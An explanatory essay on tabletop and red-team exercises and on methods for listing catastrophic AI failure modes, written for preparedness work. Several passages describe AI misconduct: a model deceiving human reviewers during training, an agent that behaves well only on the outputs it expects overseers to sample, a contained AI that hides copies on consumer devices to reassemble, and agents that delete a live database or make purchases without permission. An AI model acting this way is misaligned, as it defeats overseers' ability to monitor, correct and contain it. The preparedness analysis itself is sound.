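# Tabletop and red-team exercises for catastrophic AI failures

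## What these exercises are and where they came from

Governments, armies and companies rehearse disasters in two main ways. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would have to respond talk through a simulated crisis with a facilitator, without operating any real systems. In a red-team exercise, an authorised team acts as the adversary and attacks the organisation's real defences, people or plans. Both methods came from war planning. Emergency managers and computer-security staff later adopted them, and researchers and officials now use them to prepare for failures of advanced AI.

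A game played in the autumn of 1958 shows roughly how a tabletop crisis exercise runs. Senior scholars and officials spent three days at Endicott House, a conference centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responding to an imaginary coup in Poland. *Political Gaming*, by Bloomfield (1959), one of the organisers, describes ten teams, each playing a government or a group of governments. Games of this sort often opened with invented press releases, including dispatches from capitals, communiqués and leaked troop movements. At the RAND Corporation, the American research institute that pioneered the method, players submitted each move in writing and umpires ruled on whether it was plausible. A separate "nature" team made up events elsewhere in the world, "stirring up the mud when things got slow". The Endicott House game could have ended in five minutes if one side had felt bound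 to commit its strategic forces over Poland. Bloomfield concluded that this need not happen as long as the teams did what their governments would probably do.

Planners now call such invented events injects. An inject gives participants new information during an exercise and forces them to make a decision. The simplest tabletops have no injects. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a basic tabletop as a fixed scenario with a list of problems to discuss. In a more advanced tabletop, the facilitator introduces written messages or simulated phone calls, and the players' decisions move the story forward.

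The umpires correspond to the control team, which runs the exercise, decides the results of participants' actions and can stop the exercise. Security people call it the white cell or white team. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *White Team* gives the term two meanings. It can be the group that referees between attackers and defenders and keeps the contest from disrupting the defenders' real work, or the few people who know in advance about an unannounced attack.

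Before an exercise there is usually a playbook, a written plan for who does what when a given kind of incident occurs. Afterward, an after-action report records what the exercise showed, what needs correcting, who will correct it and by when.

The Japanese navy's war game before the battle of Midway shows how an exercise can fail when its umpires are overruled and nobody acts on its findings. On 1 May 1942 the Combined Fleet began four days of games to test its plans. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they hurt the Japanese side. Somebody asked how the carrier force would react if enemy carriers appeared on its flank. The answer was vague, the fleet's staff did not prepare for the possibility, and a month later it happened. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, lists the game among unsuccessful red teams in *The Role and Status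 of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). That seems slightly unfair to the game, since it did expose the gap in the plan.

A failure mode is a general way in which a system or an organisation fails, described without a particular cause or storyline. "The data centre loses power" is a failure mode, to which a detailed scenario might add a storm on a particular Tuesday, a flooded substation and a generator with no fuel. For AI, one failure mode is "the system acts outside its permitted limits", which leaves open why it does so.

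### What a discussion can show and what an attack can show

A tabletop exercise shows what people believe they would do. It can reveal that nobody is sure who may shut a service down, or that two departments each expect the other to call the regulator. It can also cover events that cannot be staged, such as a nuclear strike, and the choices of people whom nobody would attack for practice, such as a head of government.

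A tabletop exercise cannot show that anything works. NIST's handbook, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan et al., 2006), gives the example of a call tree, the list staff use to phone one another in an emergency. Everyone at the table can say that they would make their calls, but only a timed trial shows whether the calls get through quickly enough.

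A red team tests defences. It can find out whether the alarm goes off, how far an intruder gets before anyone notices, and whether the people on shift follow the playbook. But it can test only what its rules allow it to touch, and it has to stop short of real harm. It can't show what a board or a cabinet would decide on the third day of a disaster.

Emergency managers treat the tabletop as one of several types of exercise. The usual American scale, in FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), has seven types. The first four are discussions, and in the last three people actually do their jobs.

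| Exercise | What happens | Realism | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Presenters explain plans and authorities | None: there is no crisis to answer | The least commitment of all |
| Workshop | A group drafts a plan, procedure or agreement | None | Clear objectives and broad attendance |
| Tabletop | Players discuss a simulated emergency in a no-fault setting | Low: no equipment moves | An experienced facilitator and a scenario |
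| Game | Teams, often competing, make decisions under rules and face the results | Real decisions, no real resources | Rules, data and procedures |
| Drill | One organisation practises one function, such as an evacuation | High but narrow | Settled procedures and people who know them |
| Functional exercise | Managers run a response in real time while others simulate the movement of people and equipment | High for the command staff | Controllers, evaluators and a master list of events |
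| Full-scale exercise | Several agencies send real people and equipment to a site | Highest | The most: a large site, props and safety monitoring |

FEMA orders these exercises by the planning and training time they need, but does not give their costs. Organisations hold the more demanding ones less often. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-13*, a pamphlet on emergency action plans, calls for a tabletop exercise every year and a functional exercise every four years. It describes the tabletop as low in stress, with only rough simulation of actual conditions and plenty of time for discussion. The functional exercise puts people under time pressure and leaves little room for discussion.

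FEMA's scheme does not list red-team exercises separately. They belong near the realistic end, since the defences are real and the defenders may not know that an exercise is under way. Grance and colleagues would probably call much of this work "tests", since they use that word for trials of systems and "exercise" for trials of plans. They also acknowledge that usage varies, and that some people call any discussion-based exercise a tabletop.

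### From war games to computer security

In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers played Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game developed by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son. Blue pieces represented the Prussians and red pieces the enemy. *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, an essay from AVID, a project that catalogues AI vulnerabilities, traces the term "red team" to those colours. Elaborate rule books determined the outcomes of nineteenth-century games. "Free" games, which leave more to judgement, came later.

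Between the world wars, the games began to influence what navies bought and what governments tried. The US Naval War College ran a series from 1923 to 1935 that demonstrated how aircraft carriers could act independently of battleships, before the technology existed to try this at sea. The Defense Science Board credits the series with affecting procurement. In Germany, the Wehrmacht Academy brought politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry into its games in the 1930s. According to Bloomfield, one known game concerned how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations.

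RAND took up political games of this kind in the 1950s. Its staff first tried to quantify political and economic factors and score strategies, but soon stopped because this oversimplified the world. They kept the role-playing and the umpires. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) claimed that the games educated players, tested strategies before real events did, and identified problems that needed research. Not all of their colleagues were convinced. In 1964, Robert Levine, William Jones and the economist Thomas Schelling circulated drafts inside RAND about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games, in which Schelling defended the games. Levine thought the debate was still current enough to republish in 1991, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the exchange.

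*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993), which RAND conducted for the US Air Force, gave teams scenarios in which somebody had already used a nuclear weapon and asked them for policy responses. The study concerned nuclear proliferation, but its format could be used for other subjects. From January to June 1995, RAND ran "The Day After... in Cyberspace" for the Pentagon with senior security officials and executives of telephone and computer companies, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). RAND has since used the "The Day After..." name for games about advanced AI.

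Red teams developed alongside tabletop exercises, mostly inside the armed forces. One of the longest-running began in the early 1970s, when the US Navy set up a programme to find weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit against American missile submarines. Its analysts based their work on what was physically possible and practical at sea. The Defense Science Board thought highly of the programme but called the Pentagon's overall record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence, and others had no contact with decision-makers. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a large experiment meant to give the opposing force some freedom, controlled events so closely that free play became impossible. More recently, *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) makes a different complaint, arguing that the US Army hardly uses red teams below the level of generals.

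Civilian agencies made these exercises routine. FEMA's programme gives towns, states and companies a common method. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides ready-made tabletop packages, including a planner's handbook that players must not see (CISA, 2023). Grance and colleagues note that by 2006 NIST's rules required federal agencies to exercise or test their contingency plans and their response to computer incidents at least once a year.

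### Two meanings of "red-teaming"

The narrowest definition of a red team comes from computer security. NIST's *red team* entry defines it as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. The group aims to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The Defense Science Board uses the term more broadly to include devil's advocates and outside advisers who don't attack anything. In both usages, the red team challenges an organisation.

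In AI companies, "red-teaming" usually has a narrower meaning. Testers write hostile prompts to try to make a model do what it should refuse to do, such as explain how to build a weapon. This work is useful, but it tests the model's behaviour. A company could do it thoroughly and still not know whether its staff would notice a model misbehaving on a Sunday night, or who would have the authority to switch it off. From here on, "red-team exercise" means one that tests the organisation.

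An AI failure counts as catastrophic if it kills people on a mass scale, disables infrastructure that a society depends on, or leaves an AI system running that people cannot stop. Specialists call the last case loss of control, meaning that people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous system. It counts as catastrophic even if it hasn't killed anyone yet.

### Training, finding gaps and exploring futures

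People run exercises for three quite different reasons, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

Training is the most familiar use of these exercises. Participants learn their roles, meet the colleagues they would have to call and get some sense of the pressure. Bloomfield reported wide agreement that political games had been most successful as a teaching method. He also thought they had little to teach experienced practitioners, which is a problem because those are the people a real crisis would involve.

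Teams can also use an exercise to find gaps in a plan. In that case, a smooth run is a poor sign, or at least an uninformative one, because everyone may know the playbook by heart and the playbook may still be wrong. Grance and colleagues define training as teaching people their roles in a plan, and exercises as checking whether the plan works.

Exercises that explore possible futures are looser. The players work through a situation nobody has faced, to see which choices come up and which assumptions fail. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race between states and companies to build advanced AI, is largely of this type. Its facilitators ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) says the game aims to explore plausible futures and make players aware of catastrophic risks.

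Exploring possible futures is different from predicting them, though one can easily turn into the other. Bloomfield called the idea that games can predict the future "the ultimate temerity". He argued that simulations distort, that people are contrary, and that Americans who play Russians still think like Americans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar problem within American politics, where even American players had difficulty switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

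The Pentagon ran the Sigma games from 1962 to 1967 to try out strategies for Vietnam. One of them, described in the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64* entry, took four days in April 1964 and had three teams of about fifteen players each. Scenarios, rules and players changed from game to game, but the result was consistently that bombing would lead to a quagmire. Although the forecast was right, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds little evidence that the games changed any key American decision. One series that came true is weak evidence for trusting such forecasts without a count of the games that forecast wars that never came, and officials in 1964 had no such count. Even without trusting the forecast, they could have asked what the American plan was if bombing failed.

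## Why test a general failure and not a detailed story

The first reason to build exercises around general failures is that a general failure is more likely than any one detailed story of how it happens. An official in 1964 could have planned for the failure of bombing in Vietnam without knowing which targets would survive, how Hanoi would react or when Washington would notice. A detailed scenario would have had to specify all of these, and most of them would have been wrong.

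### The arithmetic

Suppose someone writes a story about an AI disaster with ten details, such as which company trains the system, why it goes wrong, in which month, and who notices first. If each detail has an 80% chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8 to the tenth power). At 90% per detail, the chance is about 35%, and at 50%, roughly one in a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, but 80% is probably generous, since few people could name the month of a future accident with that much confidence.

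A failure mode is more likely than any one story that leads to it, because it occurs in all of them. If the stories are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the most likely story has a 1% chance of coming true and thirty others average 0.5% each. The failure mode then has a 16% chance.

A failure mode is at least as likely as any one story about it, but it may still be improbable. Even thirty routes to a disaster can have a small combined probability.

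An exercise can use an improbable story and still be useful. The story does harm when the preparations work only if it comes true. A fire drill that assumes a fire in the kitchen still teaches people where the exits are, but a company that buys a single extinguisher and hangs it in the kitchen is poorly prepared for a fire anywhere else.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

People often find a story more convincing as it gains details, although each added detail can only make it less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an invented woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.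 Although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, 85% chose the second statement. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a statement fits the description and report that judgement as a probability.

Their experiments on forecasts come closer to what planners do. In 1982 they asked 245 students, and then 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Each person saw either the event alone or the same event with a cause.

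| Event in 1983 | Added detail | Who judged | Average estimate without the detail | Average estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes it | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

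The forecasters thought a diplomatic break accompanied by an invasion was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Another group of students read about a meek importer under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23% of the students ranked it above drug addiction. The share was 50% when the list said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police.

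Tversky and Kahneman also warned of the opposite error, which matters more for safety. People who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding. They underrate an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A failure mode is the second kind of outcome, so a team that relies on stories may overrate the disaster it has imagined and underrate disaster in general.

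How often people make this error depends on how the question is asked. In a problem about heart attacks and age, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Only 25% made the error when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error and said that the results could not show how common it is in ordinary life.

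The forecasting results also have a more charitable interpretation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman call the earthquake a "reminder" that such a flood could happen. On this reading, forecasters underestimated the bare event, and the added detail partly corrected the error. That would be a reason to show planners several routes before asking them about the general failure.

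### Fifteen American stories and what they had in common

The United States tried something like this after the attacks of September 2001. A presidential directive of December 2003 told the Department of Homeland Security to set a national goal for "all-hazards" preparedness, meaning a single system for terrorist attacks, accidents and natural disasters. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios the department worked from were attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

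The scenarios in *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) were detailed. In the first, terrorists obtain highly enriched uranium from a nuclear facility in Pakistan, smuggle the parts of a bomb into the United States, assemble it near a large city and drive it to the business district in a delivery van. That exact sequence is very unlikely, and the planners knew it. A government fact sheet, *Strengthening National Preparedness*, described the scenarios as not "exhaustive or predictive".

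The Department of Homeland Security used the stories to work out what responders would have to do. It listed the tasks that each scenario would require and combined the lists without duplicates, which left about 1,600 tasks. It worked with state and local officials to identify some 300 critical tasks, then grouped these into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue, emergency public information and mass care. Planners call this capabilities-based planning. The department's *National Preparedness Guidelines* (2007) contains a final list of 37 capabilities for officials to adapt to local risks. Exercise designers use the related idea of a response function, a task that many crises require, such as detecting, isolating, notifying or restoring.

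The fifteen crises called for many of the same tasks. *Homeland Security* (2005), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported the Department of Homeland Security's estimate that about 80% of the tasks would be necessary whatever the scenario. GAO's auditors found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to all hazards. One expert told them that the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 had combined five familiar jobs: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

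The 80% figure is somewhat suspect because eight of the fifteen scenarios were chemical or biological attacks, so some of the overlap came from the choice of scenarios. A count of tasks also doesn't show how difficult the remaining fifth might be. Even so, the auditors' interviews support the same conclusion. Of the 54 fire, police and other emergency departments that answered the question, 37 thought responding to terrorism was more similar to than different from responding to other disasters.

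Some state and local officials doubted that the scenarios were plausible and objected that so many involved terrorists. The department replied that it had not ranked the scenarios by risk and did not need to, because they were meant to cover the range of responses. That answer is fair but incomplete. GAO pointed out that the department still had to decide which gaps to pay for first, and that this requires some view of how likely different events are.

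General capabilities are also hard to measure. One of the department's desired outcomes was to get protective medicine to an entire affected population in time to prevent deaths, and it is hard to tell how close a town is to achieving that. GAO later reported that the department had first planned to measure capabilities in 2004 and had repeatedly delayed the work. Even so, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8*, which replaced the old directive in 2011, again called for a "capabilities-based approach".

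### Britain's influenza plan

British officials planned mainly for an influenza pandemic. They worked from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", an official estimate of how bad a given risk could plausibly get. In 2016 they rehearsed a severe influenza outbreak for three days in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise report concluded that the country's preparedness and response could not cope with a severe pandemic. *Lloyd*, a news story by Peters in the local-government magazine The MJ, reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that the central government had kept the lessons secret from local councils.

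The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) examined how well the country had prepared for a pandemic. NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health-service trusts, lists five flaws that the Inquiry found in the assessment of risk. The first was too much reliance on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, whereas the pandemic that reached Britain in 2020 came from a coronavirus. Planners had also concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease and neglected preventing its spread. They had given too little thought to how one risk sets off another and to long-term risks for vulnerable people, and they had not connected their assessments closely enough to their plans.

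The first two flaws probably belong together. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that planners assumed a certain level of illness and death was inevitable and did not consider suppressing the disease. Participants in an exercise that starts from this assumption can thoroughly rehearse managing hospital beds and mortuaries, but they will never have to work out who would trace the contacts of the first thousand cases. Leaving this response function out of the story did more damage than choosing the wrong virus.

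A single scenario can also lead officials to argue about whether it will happen. Mark Sedwill, a former cabinet secretary, told the Covid Inquiry that ministers and officials were slow to act in early 2020 because they focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports his evidence.

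Still, Cygnus suggests that detailed scenarios can be useful. Its main finding, that the system lacked capacity, applied to a coronavirus as much as to influenza. Officials had that finding for about three years before Covid, and the Inquiry blamed them for failing to learn from it, a failure that a better choice of scenario would not have prevented.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry still wanted planners to use scenarios. In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, it asked the UK government and the devolved administrations to assess a wider range of them instead of relying on single worst cases. It also asked for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and for teams of outside experts to put "what if" questions to officials. These teams would count as red teams under the Defense Science Board's broad definition.

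### What detailed stories do better

If asked what they would do if an AI system acted outside its permitted limits, a company's directors will probably say they would contain the system, inform the authorities and keep customers up to date. Nobody could disagree with that answer or learn anything from it.

Suppose the facilitator tells the participants that it is 2:10 on a Saturday morning, and one of the company's AI agents has rented servers from a foreign firm and is running something on them. The engineer on duty can cancel the agent's passwords but can't touch the servers. Someone has to call the firm, but the number in the playbook belongs to a salesman who left in the spring. When the firm answers, it asks what legal power the company has to demand a shutdown, and the company's lawyer doesn't know. This invented example shows how concrete facts reveal missing phone numbers and legal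 powers that a general question leaves hidden. One Hurricane Katrina responder told GAO that the aftermath of a disaster is the wrong time to be making first contact with the people you need.

The American nuclear scenario shows what detail can add at a larger scale. Its writers calculated the blast, heat and fallout from a ten-kiloton explosion in Washington. They concluded that telling people in the path of the fallout whether to leave or stay indoors would probably save more lives than rescuing people injured by the blast. They expected many rescuers to receive very large doses of radiation and noted an extreme shortage of the drugs that reduce internal contamination. A prompt such as "there has been a mass-casualty event" would hardly have led anyone to these points.

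A shared story also makes exercises comparable. *National Planning Scenarios* warns that without one, agencies rehearsing the same basic event may assume very different consequences and reach very different conclusions about what they need.

Another argument for a specific story is that people can check and criticise it. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes in detail how AI companies might build systems far more capable than people within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote it with colleagues, invite readers to send critiques and alternative scenarios. In the story, the US government uses a particular type of contract to bring a leading AI company into a closer partnership. They say they chose this contract to be concrete and are not at all confident that the government would use it. A procurement lawyer can tell them why that contract would not work, but would have little to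 criticise if the story said only that "the government becomes more involved". They also make numerical forecasts, such as a score of 65% on a test of basic computer tasks, which anyone can compare with what happened.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe the story in *AI 2027* as roughly their mode, the single path they think most likely. Their median date for AI that matches people across the board is somewhat later than the story's. For the reasons given above, even the most likely path can be very unlikely, so it is a misreading to take *AI 2027* as a forecast of one particular future. But a story can be useful even if some of its details are wrong. If the ten details in the earlier example are independent, the story has only an 11% chance of being entirely right, yet on average eight of its details will be right. Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario in 2021 that, by his and his colleagues'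 own assessment, anticipated the rise of chatbots and broad export controls on AI chips.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were misleading as the main way to judge how probable an outcome is, but useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. An exercise mostly needs scenarios for those two purposes.

Most of the useful details in these examples concern circumstances and consequences, such as the time of night, the foreign servers and the direction of the fallout, rather than the original cause. Someone planning for fallout doesn't need to know that the terrorists spent years collecting uranium. The Department of Homeland Security partly recognised this and published its fuller accounts of the perpetrators separately, for people who worked on prevention.

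### A general objective with specific injects

Many designers therefore compromise. They set a general objective, write specific injects and change the underlying cause from one run to the next.

The objective has to be general to the right degree. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of guessing what is moving in the dark. "Dog" is a sensible guess, "beagle" is rash, and "animal" is too cautious to be much use. "Handle AI incidents well" is too vague in the same way, as were the department's unmeasurable capabilities. "Stop an agent that is acting outside its limits within an hour, and find out what it has touched" leaves the cause open, but an observer can still tell whether the players managed it.

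The Saturday-morning exercise could run three times with the same opening injects. In the first run, an employee has given the agent the wrong permissions. In the second, an outsider has stolen its passwords. In the third, the agent is pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. The players do not learn the cause at the start, as they probably would not in a real crisis. A response that works well in all three runs is a fair candidate for a no-regret action, one worth taking whatever the cause. Two examples are copying the activity logs to somewhere the agent cannot reach and waking the person who has authority to shut the service down.

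This design answers much of the probability objection, because the company no longer prepares for only one story. It also keeps most of the benefits of detail. It does not solve the problem that some responses depend on what caused the failure.

Even a seemingly no-regret action, such as cancelling the agent's passwords, can warn an intruder who has a second way in that somebody has noticed. Restarting the service is harder still, because the steps depend on the cause. After a mistake with permissions, the staff can correct the setting and start again. After a theft, they must first replace the passwords and find out what else the thief has. If the agent's own aims are at fault, restarting the same model brings the problem back, and monitoring software that runs on copies of that model may be unreliable too. The company would have to call the police about a thief, but if the model were at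 fault it would have to call every other firm that uses it. A wrong guess about the cause could be dangerous between governments, and RAND's games about AI crises also ran into the problem of attribution.

The American figures show a similar limit. All five of the department's capabilities for preventing disasters were specific to terrorism, because natural disasters like hurricanes cannot be prevented. When GAO asked emergency departments about prevention, 29 of the 52 that answered thought terrorism was more different from other emergencies than similar to them. We also cannot assume that the 80% overlap carries over to AI, because an AI system, unlike a flood, might try to get around the people fighting it.

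Repeating the exercise with a different cause takes another day from senior people who have few to spare. Returning players already know the opening, but if new players replace them, a difference between two runs may have more to do with the people than with the cause, and three runs are too few to tell. The designers also have to think of the causes, and an incomplete list can mislead anyone who relies on it. Banks partly avoid this problem with reverse stress tests, which start from the bank's collapse and work back to possible causes.

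Just before the players restart the system, the facilitator can at least stop the clock and ask each of them to write down what they think went wrong. If the answers differ, the team is about to take a step that is safe if one explanation is right but dangerous if another is.

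## How a list of AI failure modes is drawn up

Exercise designers need a list of possible failures before they can choose which ones to rehearse. They can draw one up by going through a system part by part, by tracing who controls what, by imagining that a plan has already failed, or by collecting past incidents. Each method misses failures that another would catch.

### Going through the parts

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for aircraft, cars and medical devices. Analysts list a system's parts or steps, then write down how each could fail, what might cause the failure, what its effects would be and what could prevent it. They record this in a table with a row for each failure mode.

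*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an AI example in which the part being examined is the training meant to make a model behave as people want. The failure is that the model only appears to have learned this, because the training rewarded answers that tricked human reviewers. The effect is that the model later takes harmful actions nobody asked for.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links each failure to the signals staff could observe. It also includes organisational weaknesses, such as unclear escalation paths and too much trust in automated output. An exercise designer can take much of the material for an exercise from a table like this, using the signals as injects, changing the causes from one run to the next, and testing the controls.

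To rank the failures, analysts usually score each one from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

Multiplying the scores is hard to justify because they are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the size of the gaps between levels. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Suppose one failure scores 9 for severity and 2 and 3 on the other two scales, for a product of 54, and another scores 4 on all three, for a product of 64. If the team had labelled its two highest severity levels 20 and 30 instead of 9 and 10, the levels would be in the same order, but the first failure would score 120 and rank above the second.

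Multiplying the ratings can also place a catastrophic failure below a moderate one. *The Role of Risk Modeling* rates its deceptive model as catastrophic, unlikely and almost impossible to detect, and concludes that the resulting score is extreme. But on the usual scales, those ratings might be 10, 2 and 10, which multiply to 200, less than the 216 for a failure rated 6 on all three.

Researchers have tried to make the scores less subjective with machine learning and other techniques. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews this work and finds that language models score inconsistently and need a person to check them. Better scores would not fix the problem with multiplying them. A simpler precaution is to consider severity separately. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ranks AI agents' failures by multiplying severity,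 probability and exposure, but also sends failures to a human reviewer based on severity alone.

### Tracing who controls what

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues decided against FMEA because it examines parts one at a time, and a disaster can happen even when every part works as designed. They instead used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, and two related methods.

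STPA starts from a description of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowd, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified.
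2. They draw the control structure. Human overseers can update the agent or take it out of service, and they learn how it is doing from samples of its work and from other intelligence.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. An order can be missing when someone needs it, given when it does harm, given at the wrong time, or kept up for the wrong length of time. The overseers might withdraw a failing agent too late, or put it back into service in the mistaken belief that it is safe.
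4. They ask how each unsafe action could come about. In one of the resulting scenarios, the agent predicts which of its outputs the overseers will sample and behaves well only on those.

The analysts end up with a list of unsafe actions and the situations that produce them, which they use to write safety requirements. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a full description of an unsafe control action: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the circumstances, and the hazard it leads to.

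Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to an AI coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In one of the unsafe actions they list, the command to kill the agent arrives after the agent has done harm. The command may be late because the safety staff recognised the problem but had to wait for approval, or because the warning sat in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning could arrive after the company has adopted the agent's code.

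These results are more useful to an exercise designer than "the agent misbehaves" because they identify the decision to test. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the companies' published safety frameworks name someone who may expand an AI system's use but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Someone inside the companies may have that authority, and participants in a tabletop exercise would find out in about ten minutes.

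Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts using the method would draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. They did not rank their hazards because outsiders have no data on how often they occur, so a designer still has to choose among them. Barrett and colleagues say that STPA has found hazards in ordinary systems that less structured methods missed. They cite Leveson's own book for this and did not compare methods themselves. FMEA is probably good enough for a list of equipment, but STPA is better for finding out who fails to give an order in time.

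### Imagining that the plan has failed

A pre-mortem needs only a plan and the people who know it. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces that the plan has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down reasons for the failure, then the group reads them out one at a time and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Writing first gives junior staff a chance to mention doubts they would not raise with a confident boss.

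*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave more reasons for an imaginary event, and more concrete ones, when it was presented as certain. Certainty mattered more than whether the event was set in the past or the future, so a facilitator should say "this has failed" rather than "this might fail". Klein cited the paper when he wrote that "prospective hindsight", or imagining that an event has already happened, makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The experiments do not support the word "correctly", because nobody could check the reasons given for imaginary events.

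Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later asked students to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its weaknesses did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not show that the students had found its real faults.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, does something close to a pre-mortem on containment. He supposes that responders have contained a hostile AI system, then asks how they could still lose. In his answer, the system has hidden pieces of itself on thousands of consumer devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that emergency measures are ending, the program reassembles the system. The general failure mode is that responders restore services before they have removed the threat.

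### Collecting past incidents

The fourth method starts from reports of past failures. Analysts remove the details specific to each case, group similar cases and count them. This produces a list of failures that are certainly possible, with some idea of how often people report them.

Two incidents that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe show how the grouping works. A coding agent wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. These very different incidents share a failure mode, in which an agent takes a hard-to-reverse action without permission.

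Past incidents are also useful for testing a plan's thresholds. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for deciding this and tests them on real incidents.

Collections of AI failures contain only what somebody noticed and reported, so a model that deceives its overseers will not appear in them. Rare disasters will be missing too. Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating probabilities partly because no catastrophic loss of control had happened. Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead collected disasters that other people had written about.

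### Four ways of sorting loss of control

Analysts who have applied these methods to loss of control have produced quite different categories.

Barrett and colleagues sort failures by where control breaks down. The people in charge may be unwilling to switch a system off because they depend on it, or may have an outdated idea of what it can do. The system may ignore an order, or the feedback people receive may be late or false. The analysis covers only people overseeing a single system containing AI and leaves out groups of interacting agents.

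Stix and colleagues sort by the size of the damage. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that count as loss of control, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. They divide events into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which they took from a US government threshold for national-level cyberattacks and adjusted for inflation.
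- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios, which all end in human extinction, belong here.

Their graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they used the same cost estimate for both, so the graph cannot show a severe failure that is easy to stop or a mild one that lasts for years. They considered the two measures nearly equivalent for their 12 scenarios. An exercise designer would still want to separate them, because short, severe failures and long, mild ones strain different people.

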